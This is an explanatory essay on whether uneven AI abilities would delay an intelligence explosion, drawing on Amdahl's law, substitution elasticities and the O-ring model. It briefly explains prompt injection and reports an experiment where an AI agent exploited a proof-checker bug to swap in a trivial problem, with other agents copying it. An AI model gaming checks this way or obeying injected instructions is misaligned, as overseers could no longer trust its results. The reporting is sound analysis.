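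AI's poor learning on the job would matter less if companies could train it on enough examples of every job, but collecting them might take years or decades. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that such data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

### Adversaries and costly mistakes

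In many real settings, unlike in most tests, someone is trying to make the AI fail. A *prompt injection* attack, for example, hides instructions in a web page or an email to make an AI agent that reads it follow them. An attacker needs only one input that works, so a system that behaves well 99% of the time may still be unsafe to use. Toner contrasts a professor and some graduate students, who only want the AI to help them, with businesses on the open web and armed forces, whose opponents are highly motivated to trick it.

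Even friendly users can lead an AI into mistakes. Toner describes Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. After employees asked for tungsten cubes, Claude stocked metal objects without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. It also sometimes made up the account where customers should send money.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate in Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the consequences of errors explain much of where AI agents do and don't work well. A tool that writes research reports was more useful than one that shops online, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a wrong purchase costs money.

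Toner grants that models are becoming somewhat harder to manipulate, and companies can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve payments. But better AI also helps attackers. AI agents solved 93% of a set of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% two years earlier, according to AI Index figures reported by ScienceBlog. Models' vulnerability to manipulation could therefore last even while they improve at everything, though mainly in settings open to strangers.

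### Physical work and relationships

Many people define artificial general intelligence as the ability to do any cognitive task, often meaning any task a person could do remotely. Toner points out that people who use this definition already assume very uneven AI, because it leaves out physical work. Robots succeed at only about 12% of real household tasks such as folding laundry, according to the same Index figures. A program can run thousands of trials while a robot folds one shirt. Wei thinks progress has been faster in the digital world because iteration is faster there, which may explain why robots have improved slowly.

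Some remote work also depends on physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his laboratory equipment and tries again when they don't quite work. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, which would count as a cognitive task. But Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI giving equally good advice without the colleague's decades of hands-on work.

She sees a similar problem with relationships. AI can already build rapport with one person by text, but running a video meeting of people with conflicting aims is much harder, and so is earning a supplier's trust over several years.

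Robots already suit some laboratory work, such as mixing powders or liquids and measuring the properties of the result. Douglas also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expect. Physical dexterity is still the largest of the weaknesses discussed here, and the clearest case for premise 2.

### Weaknesses that have closed

AI weaknesses have often disappeared soon after people pointed them out. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member describes predicting on 14 January how AI would progress in 2026. Within about two months, the software engineering forecasts looked much too conservative. The table shows how several recent weaknesses have changed.

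| Weakness | Earlier result | Later result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 60% | Near 100%, a year later | Closed on this test |
| Puzzles without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | 7.8%, July 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | Closed on this test |
| Reproducing the debate experiment | Nearly all attempts failed before GPT-5 | All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded | Closed for this experiment |
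| Ordinary computer tasks (OSWorld) | 12% | 66%, about a year later; people score 72% | Nearly closed |
| Paid freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 2.5%, 2025 | 15.8%, mid-2026 | Mostly open |

Toner's *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (May 2025) listed hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), poor reliability and limited memory among the limits of then-current models. The tests of learning on the job show that memory is still a clear weakness. Odd gaps in perception also lasted into 2026. TinyFish reports that a leading model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

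This record probably makes weaknesses look more temporary than they are. The table includes only tasks that somebody has built a test for, and tasks that are easy to test are usually easy to train on. It leaves out weaknesses that nobody knows how to score. A higher test score also doesn't always mean that AI can do the actual work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes that METR found many AI solutions that passed SWE-bench were not good enough for a software project to accept. Still, scores on the freelance projects, which human evaluators judge, have also risen, though more slowly.

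### Waves and tides

A study by Mertens and colleagues from the research group MIT FutureTech, first released in April 2026, found broad improvement instead of abrupt jumps. They call the broad pattern a rising tide, in which success rises gradually on nearly all tasks at once. In a crashing wave, AI goes from almost never succeeding at a narrow set of tasks to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites METR's work on time horizons as evidence for waves.

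The researchers used GPT-4 to search O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, for tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic cases of each task, with all the necessary information included, and the researchers gave these to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored 7 or more, which meant it was good enough to use without edits.

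In the first version, which covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations, Mertens and colleagues estimated that success on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. In the larger revision, with data up to July 2026, they estimate that success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to more than 70% over the same period, and that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

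To tell a wave from a tide, the researchers fitted the equation

P(success) = Λ(α + δR + β log₁₀ T),

where R is the model's release date, T is the time the task takes a person, and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the starting level, and δ measures how fast newer models improve. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A steep slope means that, at any moment, AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, so each improvement quickly carries it over a narrow band of tasks. That is a wave.

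Mertens and colleagues estimate that β, the slope of AI success against task length, is −0.27. At that slope, an AI that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. They find a steeper slope of −1.08 on METR's software and research tasks, which would cut 60% to about 34%. They suggest that the slope depends on how many steps in a row must go right. One early mistake can ruin a long programming task, whereas mistakes in much office work do less damage.

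Success rates varied fairly modestly between occupations. Averaged across all the models, they ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69.0% on the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair work. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most fields.

If ability arrives in waves, AI may fail at a task for years and then improve quickly, so failure now is poor evidence that a weakness will last. The ARC-AGI-3 gap closed in two months, which looks like a wave. If ability rises like a tide, no text-based skill falls far behind the others, but each takes years to become reliable. At the study's estimated pace, a failure rate of 30% in the summer of 2025 would fall to 15% in early 2028 and 7.5% in the summer of 2030. The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow.

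The tide therefore gives premise 2 only limited support. AI would remain unreliable at much work for several years, but it would be about equally unreliable at most of it, and the delay argument depends on some skill falling well behind. The study is also a poor test of most of the causes that Toner and others propose. Each case came with its context and required only one written answer, so the AI didn't have to remember last week's work, resist an attacker, use a tool or win anyone's trust. The study included hard-to-check work such as management, and AI improved at it, but the raters judged only the written answers, not whether the advice worked. Mertens himself told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates don't show what share of tasks companies could automate today.

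### Improving but falling further behind

A weakness can shrink while the gap between it and AI's best skills grows. Suppose AI can do easily checked tasks of up to 10 hours and hard-to-check tasks of up to one hour. If the first limit doubles every three months and the second every year, then after three years AI can do easily checked tasks of about 41,000 hours, or some 20 working years, and hard-to-check tasks of up to eight hours. The ratio between the two limits has grown from 10 to more than 5,000.

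Something like this seems to be happening in software. A Redwood Research author had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. In April 2026 the author estimated that it was about 20 times as long, and thought a ratio well above 100 was plausible. AI's taste and judgement, however, were improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. The author tentatively explains this by saying that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the particular field, and that pretraining is improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Coey likewise thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because its best keeps rising while its worst stays below human level.

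Premise 2 depends on the absolute level of the weak skill. In the example above, a job that needs hard-to-check tasks lasting one working day would have no weak spot left after three years, however large the ratio had become, but a job that needs such tasks lasting a month would still have one. The ratio affects the size of the delay, which is measured against AI of the same average ability. As the strong skills pull ahead, that average rises, and the weak skill holds AI back by more.

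The evidence supports premise 2 for only some weaknesses. AI's weaknesses at reading long documents, operating software and solving unfamiliar puzzles are unlikely to last, but its weakness at physical dexterity is likely to. Learning on the job and judgement in hard-to-check work fall in between, and they matter most for AI research. In April, a Redwood Research author judged that AI was at least several years from matching the research taste of the best human experts at the current rate of progress. The same author had just admitted to underestimating AI, but on tasks that are easy to check.

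## How one weak task can hold back a whole process

If AI's research taste stays below that of the best people for several years, the effect on AI research could be anything from trivial to decisive, depending on how much of the work needs taste (premise 3) and whether people, money or a different way of working can make up for the lack of it (premise 4). Engineers and economists have studied the same problem in computers and factories for decades. Their arithmetic helps explain why two people who agree about what AI can do today may disagree by years about what follows.

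### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 hours. AI makes 90 of them go 100 times faster and does nothing for the other 10. The 90 hours shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 hours and runs about 9 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 10 hours in place, so the speed-up can never pass 10. In general, if a share s of the time stays as it was and the rest goes N times faster, then

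speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which is always less than 1/s.

This is Amdahl's law, after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), who argued against building computers from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions computers then ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and seemed to have to run one after another. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but almost certainly couldn't cut it to a third, which limited the gain from extra processors to five to seven times.

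The same limit applies in factories. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots that took over cable soldering in the production of electric motors. The researchers estimate that the stage they joined became 81% to 99% more productive, but it had taken only about a tenth of the 53 minutes needed for each motor, so output of the whole process rose by about 5%. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the law to research: if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

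The law is arithmetic, so any dispute is about its inputs. One easy mistake is to use the share of cases AI handles instead of the share of hours those cases took. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which is about automating reviews inside organisations, points out that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take longer than average. If AI handles 90% of cases but the other 10% used to take 40% of the hours, it can make the work at most 2.5 times faster. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, suggests that the slow part of work shared with AI agents is the decisions that are new to the agent and need human judgement. Those decisions are unlikely to be quick.

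The formula also assumes that people will keep doing the same project. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results for three physics and engineering programs on a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Steps that could not run in parallel took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time, which under Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson got more than 1,000 on all three, because scientists with a faster machine run a bigger simulation, with a finer grid, and the slow part hardly grows.

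If the people in the first example kept working for 100 hours, with 10 on the slow tasks and 90 on the fast ones, they would get through what used to be 9,010 hours of work. Whether that is worth 90 times as much depends on the work. A simulation with a finer grid is a better simulation, but a team that runs 100 times as many experiments without choosing them more carefully will learn more, though probably not 100 times more.

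### How far one input can replace another

Economists put a number on this, the elasticity of substitution. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs it is

Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is output, and X and Z are the amounts of the two inputs, for example the number of experiments a team runs and the judgement it puts into choosing them. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much X matters compared with Z. The elasticity is σ, and ρ expresses it in a form that suits the algebra. "Constant" means that σ doesn't change with the amounts of the inputs. When σ is close to 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra ones of either kind are useless. When σ is very large, they are nearly interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the product X^a·Z^(1 − a).

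Now give the two inputs equal weight, start both at 1 so that output is also 1, and raise only X.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output when X rises 100-fold | Limit on output however far X rises |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30 | None |

The same superhuman ability produces a doubling in one row and a thirtyfold gain in another. Much of the disagreement about delay is about the elasticity of substitution between what AI does well and what it does badly, even when neither side mentions it. People who expect a long delay in effect assume it is well below 1, while those who expect no delay put it near 1 or higher, or else think the weak input will soon improve too.

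An elasticity below 1 always limits output, but the limit can be high. At 0.8, output could still grow 16-fold with no improvement in the weak input, which might be enough for a very rapid change. The elasticity may also not be constant. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single fixed value for how well AI and human labour replace each other. Its developers call this quite simplified, since the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time. An elasticity estimated from small changes may be a poor guide to a 100-fold one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity between computing power and human labour in AI research in two ways. This elasticity affects how long a software-driven acceleration could last, as a passage from Epoch AI explains in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent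 a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

A dispute over the AI 2027 scenario concerned the same point. The scenario's forecasters expected AI to speed up AI research 25-fold once it matched the best human researchers, and eventually 250-fold and 2,000-fold. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speed-ups this large are possible only if almost none of the work stays slow. By Amdahl's formula, a 250-fold speed-up requires that less than 0.4% of the original work stay at human speed, and a 2,000-fold one less than 0.05%.

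The forecasters had anticipated the objection. If an AI is excellent at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, and carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at a factor of 2. But if the AI's choices are much better than people's, researchers learn more from each experiment, and progress can more than double. In the formula's terms, the forecasters treated the number of experiments and the quality of the choices as inputs that multiply, with an elasticity of 1.

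The critic replied that research consists of many different activities, and that progress is not simply those activities multiplied together. The critic also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well. That order fits how work is now divided at OpenAI, where people still supply most of the ideas. If the critic is right about the order, the number of experiments is the strong input and judgement is the weak one, which is the reverse of the forecasters' example.

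In the comments, though, the critic conceded that the objection rested mostly on a misunderstanding. The forecasters defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do everything researchers at an AI company do, so by definition little slow work would remain. That answers the point about Amdahl's law, but if AI stays weak at one part of research for years, it takes years longer to meet that definition, and the huge speed-ups start later.

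### When quality multiplies

Amdahl's law is about time, but in many processes the problem is mistakes. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) proposes a different model for those processes. The model is named after the O-rings, or sealing rings, in the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made this one kind malfunction.

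In the model, making a product takes n tasks. Each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after that worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing it perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining everything. Leaving out machinery, the value of the product is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If the quality of a process is the product of the quality of its tasks, ten tasks at 0.99 each give about 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.5, the result is 0.46, although average quality has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.94. Making the other nine tasks perfect would raise the result only to 0.5. In Kremer's example, everyone in an economy becomes half as good at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, and production falls by 75%.

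The O-ring model caps quality at perfection, so doing nine tasks perfectly can't make up for doing the tenth badly. Its formula looks like the constant-elasticity function at σ = 1, but that function has no such cap, so enough of one input can always make up for another. The cap makes the O-ring model the best case for the delay argument. The model fits work where AI is better because it makes fewer mistakes, but it fits less well where AI can be many times better than a person, as in finding ideas no person would have found.

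In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to AI and find that workers ease the bottleneck by dividing their working time among the tasks machines haven't taken over. Someone who used to spend ten hours a week on each of four tasks can, after machines take three, spend forty on the fourth and do it better. The worker's pay can rise, because the value of everything the machines produce now depends on that one remaining task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of exposure to automation, which in effect average over tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

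How much this helps AI research depends on whether more time improves judgement. Spending forty hours on a legal brief or on checking a dataset will improve the result. It is less clear that a researcher with four times as long to think would pick a better research direction, since choosing well seems to depend on experience and partly on luck.

### Ways round a weak task

Premise 4 is that nothing can make up for AI's weaknesses. The most obvious remedy is to move people onto the weak task. Amdahl's law already assumes this, since the hours saved on the fast part go towards the slow part, but the constant-elasticity example above did not. Suppose X and Z come from two equal groups of workers, AI makes X workers 100 times as productive, and the elasticity is 0.5. If no one switches tasks, output doubles. If most of the X workers switch to Z, it rises to 3.3 times its original level.

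Cochrane reviews combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence shows. *The Shape of AI* describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve of them in two days, which would have taken about twelve years of human work. The AI was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person had to. These tasks were a very small part of the work, and the speed-up was still enormous.

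An intelligence explosion in the strict sense rules out hiring more researchers, which limits how much a company can gain by moving people onto the work AI does badly. If its researchers spend a tenth of their time choosing research directions, handing everything else to AI can raise that time at most tenfold.

Another way is to redesign the process so that it depends less on the weak task. Kremer describes how McDonald's arranged its own beef production in Russia because it couldn't buy good enough beef there and wasn't allowed to import it. Firms can also switch to simpler products with fewer steps that can go wrong.

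A firm can also redesign work in a stranger way, by giving AI the step it does badly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, and the AI starts again if that result is wrong. The paper's example has three steps and measures effort in human time.

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance the AI succeeds | Cheaper on its own |
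|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | Person |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | Person |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI |

Giving each step to whoever does it more cheaply costs 35.4 units, which is 25 plus 6 plus 4.4, the average cost of checking the third step until it comes out right. If the AI does all three steps, it gets the whole sequence right only about 26% of the time, so it needs nearly four attempts on average. But each attempt costs only the 4 units of checking at the end, so the average total is 15.6. The firm therefore saves more than half by letting the AI do all three steps, even though the AI fails at the second step 70% of the time.

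The order of steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI. If the two better steps are adjacent, AI does both. So weak spots limit AI use more when they are scattered through a job than when they are grouped together. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find in records of actual AI use that AI does a given step more often in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones.

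The savings in the three-step example rest on generous assumptions. The model counts only human time, so the AI's attempts add nothing to the total. It also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm and that the person at the end always notices a mistake. These are close to the conditions that make a task easy to train AI on. The last assumption fails for work whose results are hard to judge, such as work that depends on research taste.

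Whether a firm can make up for low quality with quantity also depends on whether someone can recognise a good result. Kremer assumes a firm can't make this substitution, since two mediocre chefs don't add up to one good one. The economist Garett Jones's model, which Collins describes in *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, adds a "foolproof" sector, including cleaning and gardening, where a couple of less skilled workers can replace a skilled one. AI widens that sector by lowering the cost of extra attempts. If an AI gets something right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will be right. But if nobody can recognise the right one, picking at random still gives only a 30% chance. Attempts by the same model also tend to share blind spots, so the real gain is smaller.

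Finally, a customer can accept a worse result. Kremer notes that clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and plenty of buyers want them. Cheap AI work that is a bit worse than a professional's could change an industry in the same way, even if the weakness never went away. Customers can easily accept lower quality in a slide deck, but it is very hard to accept in a bridge or a drug. AI research is somewhere in between, because companies can tolerate many failed small experiments, but a mistake in a large training run wastes a lot of scarce computing power.

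### When a bottleneck breaks

Mollick also uses slide decks to show how AI can become good at a weak task almost overnight. For over a year, AI models had been able to summarise a book and decide what each slide should contain. They lacked only a good way to make the pictures, so they had to build the slides by writing computer code, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google combined its Gemini model with a much better image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and its NotebookLM application began to draw each slide as a single picture, in any style the user asked for.

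*The Shape of AI* uses the term "reverse salient" for the one technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. The term comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electrical systems. AI companies work hardest on whatever is holding their models back, as they did with mathematics, so an important weakness may not last as long as an unimportant one. Amdahl made a similar point in 1967, when he wrote that it was hard to foresee how engineers would get past the current bottlenecks in single computers, but that they had got past all the earlier ones.

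Amdahl's formula shows why the gains come so late. If AI works 100 times faster than people, automating 90% of the hours speeds up the whole process 9-fold, and automating 95% speeds it up 17-fold. Automating 99% gives a 50-fold speed-up, and automating the last 1% doubles that to 100-fold. Workers' need to stay skilled can make this pattern more pronounced. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, considers jobs in which doing one task keeps a person good at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little or nothing, because workers still do some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds much more. An AI researcher who still runs some experiments personally, to keep a feel for which ones are worth running, may be an example.

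Slow growth in output is weak evidence that AI has much further to go, because output would grow slowly whether AI were generally poor or excellent at everything except one task. Once that task improves, the next-weakest task limits output. When Mollick wrote, for example, users couldn't yet edit the new slides, and a consultant still had to persuade a client's quarrelling departments to agree on what the slides should say.

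## Whether being good at AI research is enough

Premise 3 of the delay argument is that AI's lasting weaknesses fall on tasks essential to AI research or the economy. For an intelligence explosion, only AI research matters. If an AI makes slides that nobody can edit, that holds back a consultant but doesn't affect how fast an AI company can train its next model. Two equally uneven AI systems could therefore have opposite effects on an intelligence explosion, depending on whether AI research is among their strengths or their weaknesses.

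### Four imagined cases

Suppose AI is either ahead of people or behind them at AI research, and either ahead or behind at most other paid work. AI is ahead if it does better alone than the best human experts, and behind if it still needs people for some essential part of the work.

| AI research | Most other paid work | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Ahead | Probably an intelligence explosion, since AI companies can use a better model at once and other employers take longer |
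| Ahead | Behind | An intelligence explosion, if automated research is enough to cause one |
| Behind | Ahead | An economic transformation |
| Behind | Behind | Neither, until AI improves |

The delay argument holds in its strict form only if AI is behind at AI research and ahead at most other work. For example, AI might keep a firm's accounts, settle insurance claims and design buildings better than any person, but be unable to tell which idea for training a model is worth a month of computing power. People at AI companies would still have to choose, so AI progress would depend on how fast they could choose well. Meanwhile, the economy could change enormously. The profits would pay for more chips and more human researchers, which would speed up AI progress, but that speedup wouldn't count as an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

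If AI is better at AI research than at other work, its unevenness brings an intelligence explosion forward. Suppose AI's average ability rises by 10 points a year, and AI takes over any kind of work once it scores 100 points at it. An AI that is equally good at everything takes over all work in the year its average reaches 100. An AI that is 20 points better at AI research than its average takes over that research two years earlier, and one that is 20 points worse takes it over two years later.

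AI still depends on people for essential parts of both kinds of work, and it is unclear which kind it will take over first.

### What AI companies are aiming for

OpenAI has said publicly that it wants to automate AI research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress towards the automated researcher.

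OpenAI could reach its 2028 goal without AI surpassing people at AI research, because the goal describes a researcher that works under human supervision. If people still had to choose the research directions, AI would depend on them for an essential part of the work. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and it added in November that its reports on research automation do not signal an intention to pursue such self-improvement.

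AI research has practical advantages as a first target for automation. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) points out that computers can check code and that AI companies already employ the experts. A company can also see where its AI fails at the company's own research and build training tasks to fix those failures. It can't observe failures in a hospital or a law firm in the same way.

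*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that companies will increasingly assign staff to improve the abilities that help build the next model. It expects that, for a year or two, public models will be much worse than they could be at tasks unrelated to AI research. Teachers and fiction writers would then experience automation more abruptly than AI researchers do. If the forecast is right, some of AI's weaknesses persist because companies give them little attention, and those weaknesses could shrink quickly once companies worked on them.

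Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will take over much ordinary work before it fully automates research, because full automation of research requires such a wide range of skills. For example, Epoch AI judged that only six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning, such as writing or mathematics, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other eight involved laboratory equipment, work with other people or the management of long projects. Epoch AI expects an extended period in which AI is better than people at some tasks but worse at others that the same work requires.

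This evidence is weaker for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. But AI researchers also need to run long projects, coordinate with colleagues and use judgement. AI's skill within the field is also very uneven. For example, OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at launching them.

AI could also take over ordinary work first because the standard there is lower. Most employers need the judgement of a competent employee, while an AI company replacing its researchers has to match the judgement of some of the best in the world. But AI hasn't taken over ordinary work yet either, and the best systems still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. On balance, AI is more likely to pull ahead at AI research first, and the main reason to doubt this is research taste.

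### Could automated researchers repair everything else?

If AI does pull ahead at AI research, many people expect its other weaknesses to disappear soon afterwards. In the scenario Transformer describes, AI automates its own research and within months produces synthetic (AI-generated) training data and practice environments for the next models. It then develops a way of learning as efficient as a person's, and needs only a little real-world data to confirm that the method works elsewhere. In this scenario, AI could transform the world less than a year after automating its own improvement.

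This repair claim rests on three assumptions:

- AI's weakness at other work is a machine-learning problem that has a solution.
- Finding the solution takes only computing power and synthetic data.
- What AI learns that way carries over to real work.

Humans are the best evidence that AI could have far better sample efficiency, meaning that it could learn from far fewer examples. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. But we can't infer from this how long it would take to find an equally efficient method for machines. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think present methods might reach human level if researchers add missing parts such as continual learning. If AI needs a wholly new approach instead, they consider the timing nearly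 impossible to predict.

In some fields, computing power and synthetic data are enough to improve AI. AI can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers check out and train on them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. This method is harder to apply to running a restaurant, because no such rules determine whether a restaurant is well run.

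Even where checking is easy, a system that improves itself may learn to exploit flaws in the checker. In an experiment Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if companies can't produce reliable tests as fast as their systems improve. They don't yet know of a good way to test general ability beyond the human level.

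### The data objection

Reed (2026) builds a broader objection on this problem in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. But Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would mostly get better at its own tests, and would perform worse than expected outside the data centre.

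The objection starts from the idea that AI gets good at what it practises. Like Patel, Reed sees evidence of this in the practice environments that AI companies buy. Mechanize, which builds such environments, says an engineer spends about a week on each one to fix a single failure observed in a leading model.

AI companies also lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet is full of descriptions of work and advice about it, but it has few records of people doing the work step by step. Programming is the main exception, because programs are text and programmers have published billions of lines of them. Nothing similar exists for closing an investment deal, and better sample efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data. Reed notes that Claude can write compelling strategy advice for the card game Dominion without being very good at the game, and compares this to training AlphaZero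 on chess commentary without any games.

Simulation can't always supply the missing data. Whether a new restaurant will succeed depends on what thousands of potential customers want, and many of them don't know until they see the menu and the prices. Reed compares this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets bring out information nobody has beforehand. However intelligent it was, an AI in a data centre could not simulate those customers accurately, because the information doesn't exist until the restaurant opens. AI companies would have to get the data by selling AI throughout the economy or by running businesses themselves.

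Collecting the data may also be slow. Reed told Transformer to imagine that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each action. Even then, it might take months to gather enough recordings, the first attempt to train on them would probably fail, and problems like these could add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments, described a shortage of experts. To train models to resist prompt injection, the company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire.

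The broad improvement in written work that Mertens and colleagues found is only weak evidence against Reed. A model could improve steadily at writing plausible management advice without getting any better at managing, which is the pattern Reed describes.

### Whether general ability comes with scale

The data objection would be much weaker if models became good at everything simply by getting larger. Something like this happened until about 2023, as each bigger model trained on internet text picked up abilities that nobody had targeted. Reed quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang on what has changed since then: "now we put in the work to unlock each one".

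Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question. They use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything. They connect the two with a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every task a computer could in principle set, giving simpler tasks more weight. Given ideal algorithms, the score rises smoothly as computing power grows. Real systems may still improve unevenly, and two with similar scores may be good at very different things. So even a steady rise in the score wouldn't show that any particular weakness was about to disappear.

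As models have scaled up, their performance on the prediction task they train on has improved in a regular way, but researchers can't tell from this which useful abilities will come with it. Genewein and colleagues argue that more computing power would be enough in theory, because a system could search through every possible explanation and plan. But the computation needed for such a search grows so fast that, in practice, progress depends on built-in assumptions that narrow the search. Those assumptions eventually limit what the system can do, and then researchers need new ideas as well as more chips.

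Scale could also mean more copies of the same model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. Within a few years a company might run millions of human-level systems. Together they could do far more than any one of them on work that divides into parts, but it is less clear that they would overcome a weakness they all share. A million copies that have never run a restaurant could produce a million plans for one and still have no way to tell which is best. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group gains when all its members are alike.

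### A learner that needs little data

Forethought gives the main reply to Reed. It accepts that skills transfer poorly (a network trained on chess is bad at Go, for example) but argues that training methods transfer well, as AlphaZero's method works for both games. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text and also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human learning evolved on the savannah, and people now use it to learn string theory. If AI systems doing research in a data centre invented a much better way of learning, AI could then learn each job from about as many examples as a person needs, or fewer, instead of millions.

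Researchers could test whether their learning method transfers before relying on it. Forethought suggests developing it on programming and mathematics, then trying it on very different digital tasks, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and confusing government computer systems. A method that worked on all of them would probably work on most jobs too. Reed doubts that researchers could judge a learning method without a rich enough set of real problems. Forethought replies that the range of digital tasks is already vast and that AI companies would have access to some real ones. Human learning also transfers to modern work, even though it didn't evolve for that work.

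Forethought's examples don't all support this equally. AlphaZero's method carried over to Go, but the program had to play millions of games of Go to become good at it. Transformers likewise needed enormous numbers of images to learn image recognition. These cases show that a method can work in many fields, but not that it can do so with little data. Human learning works across many fields with little data, so it is a much better example.

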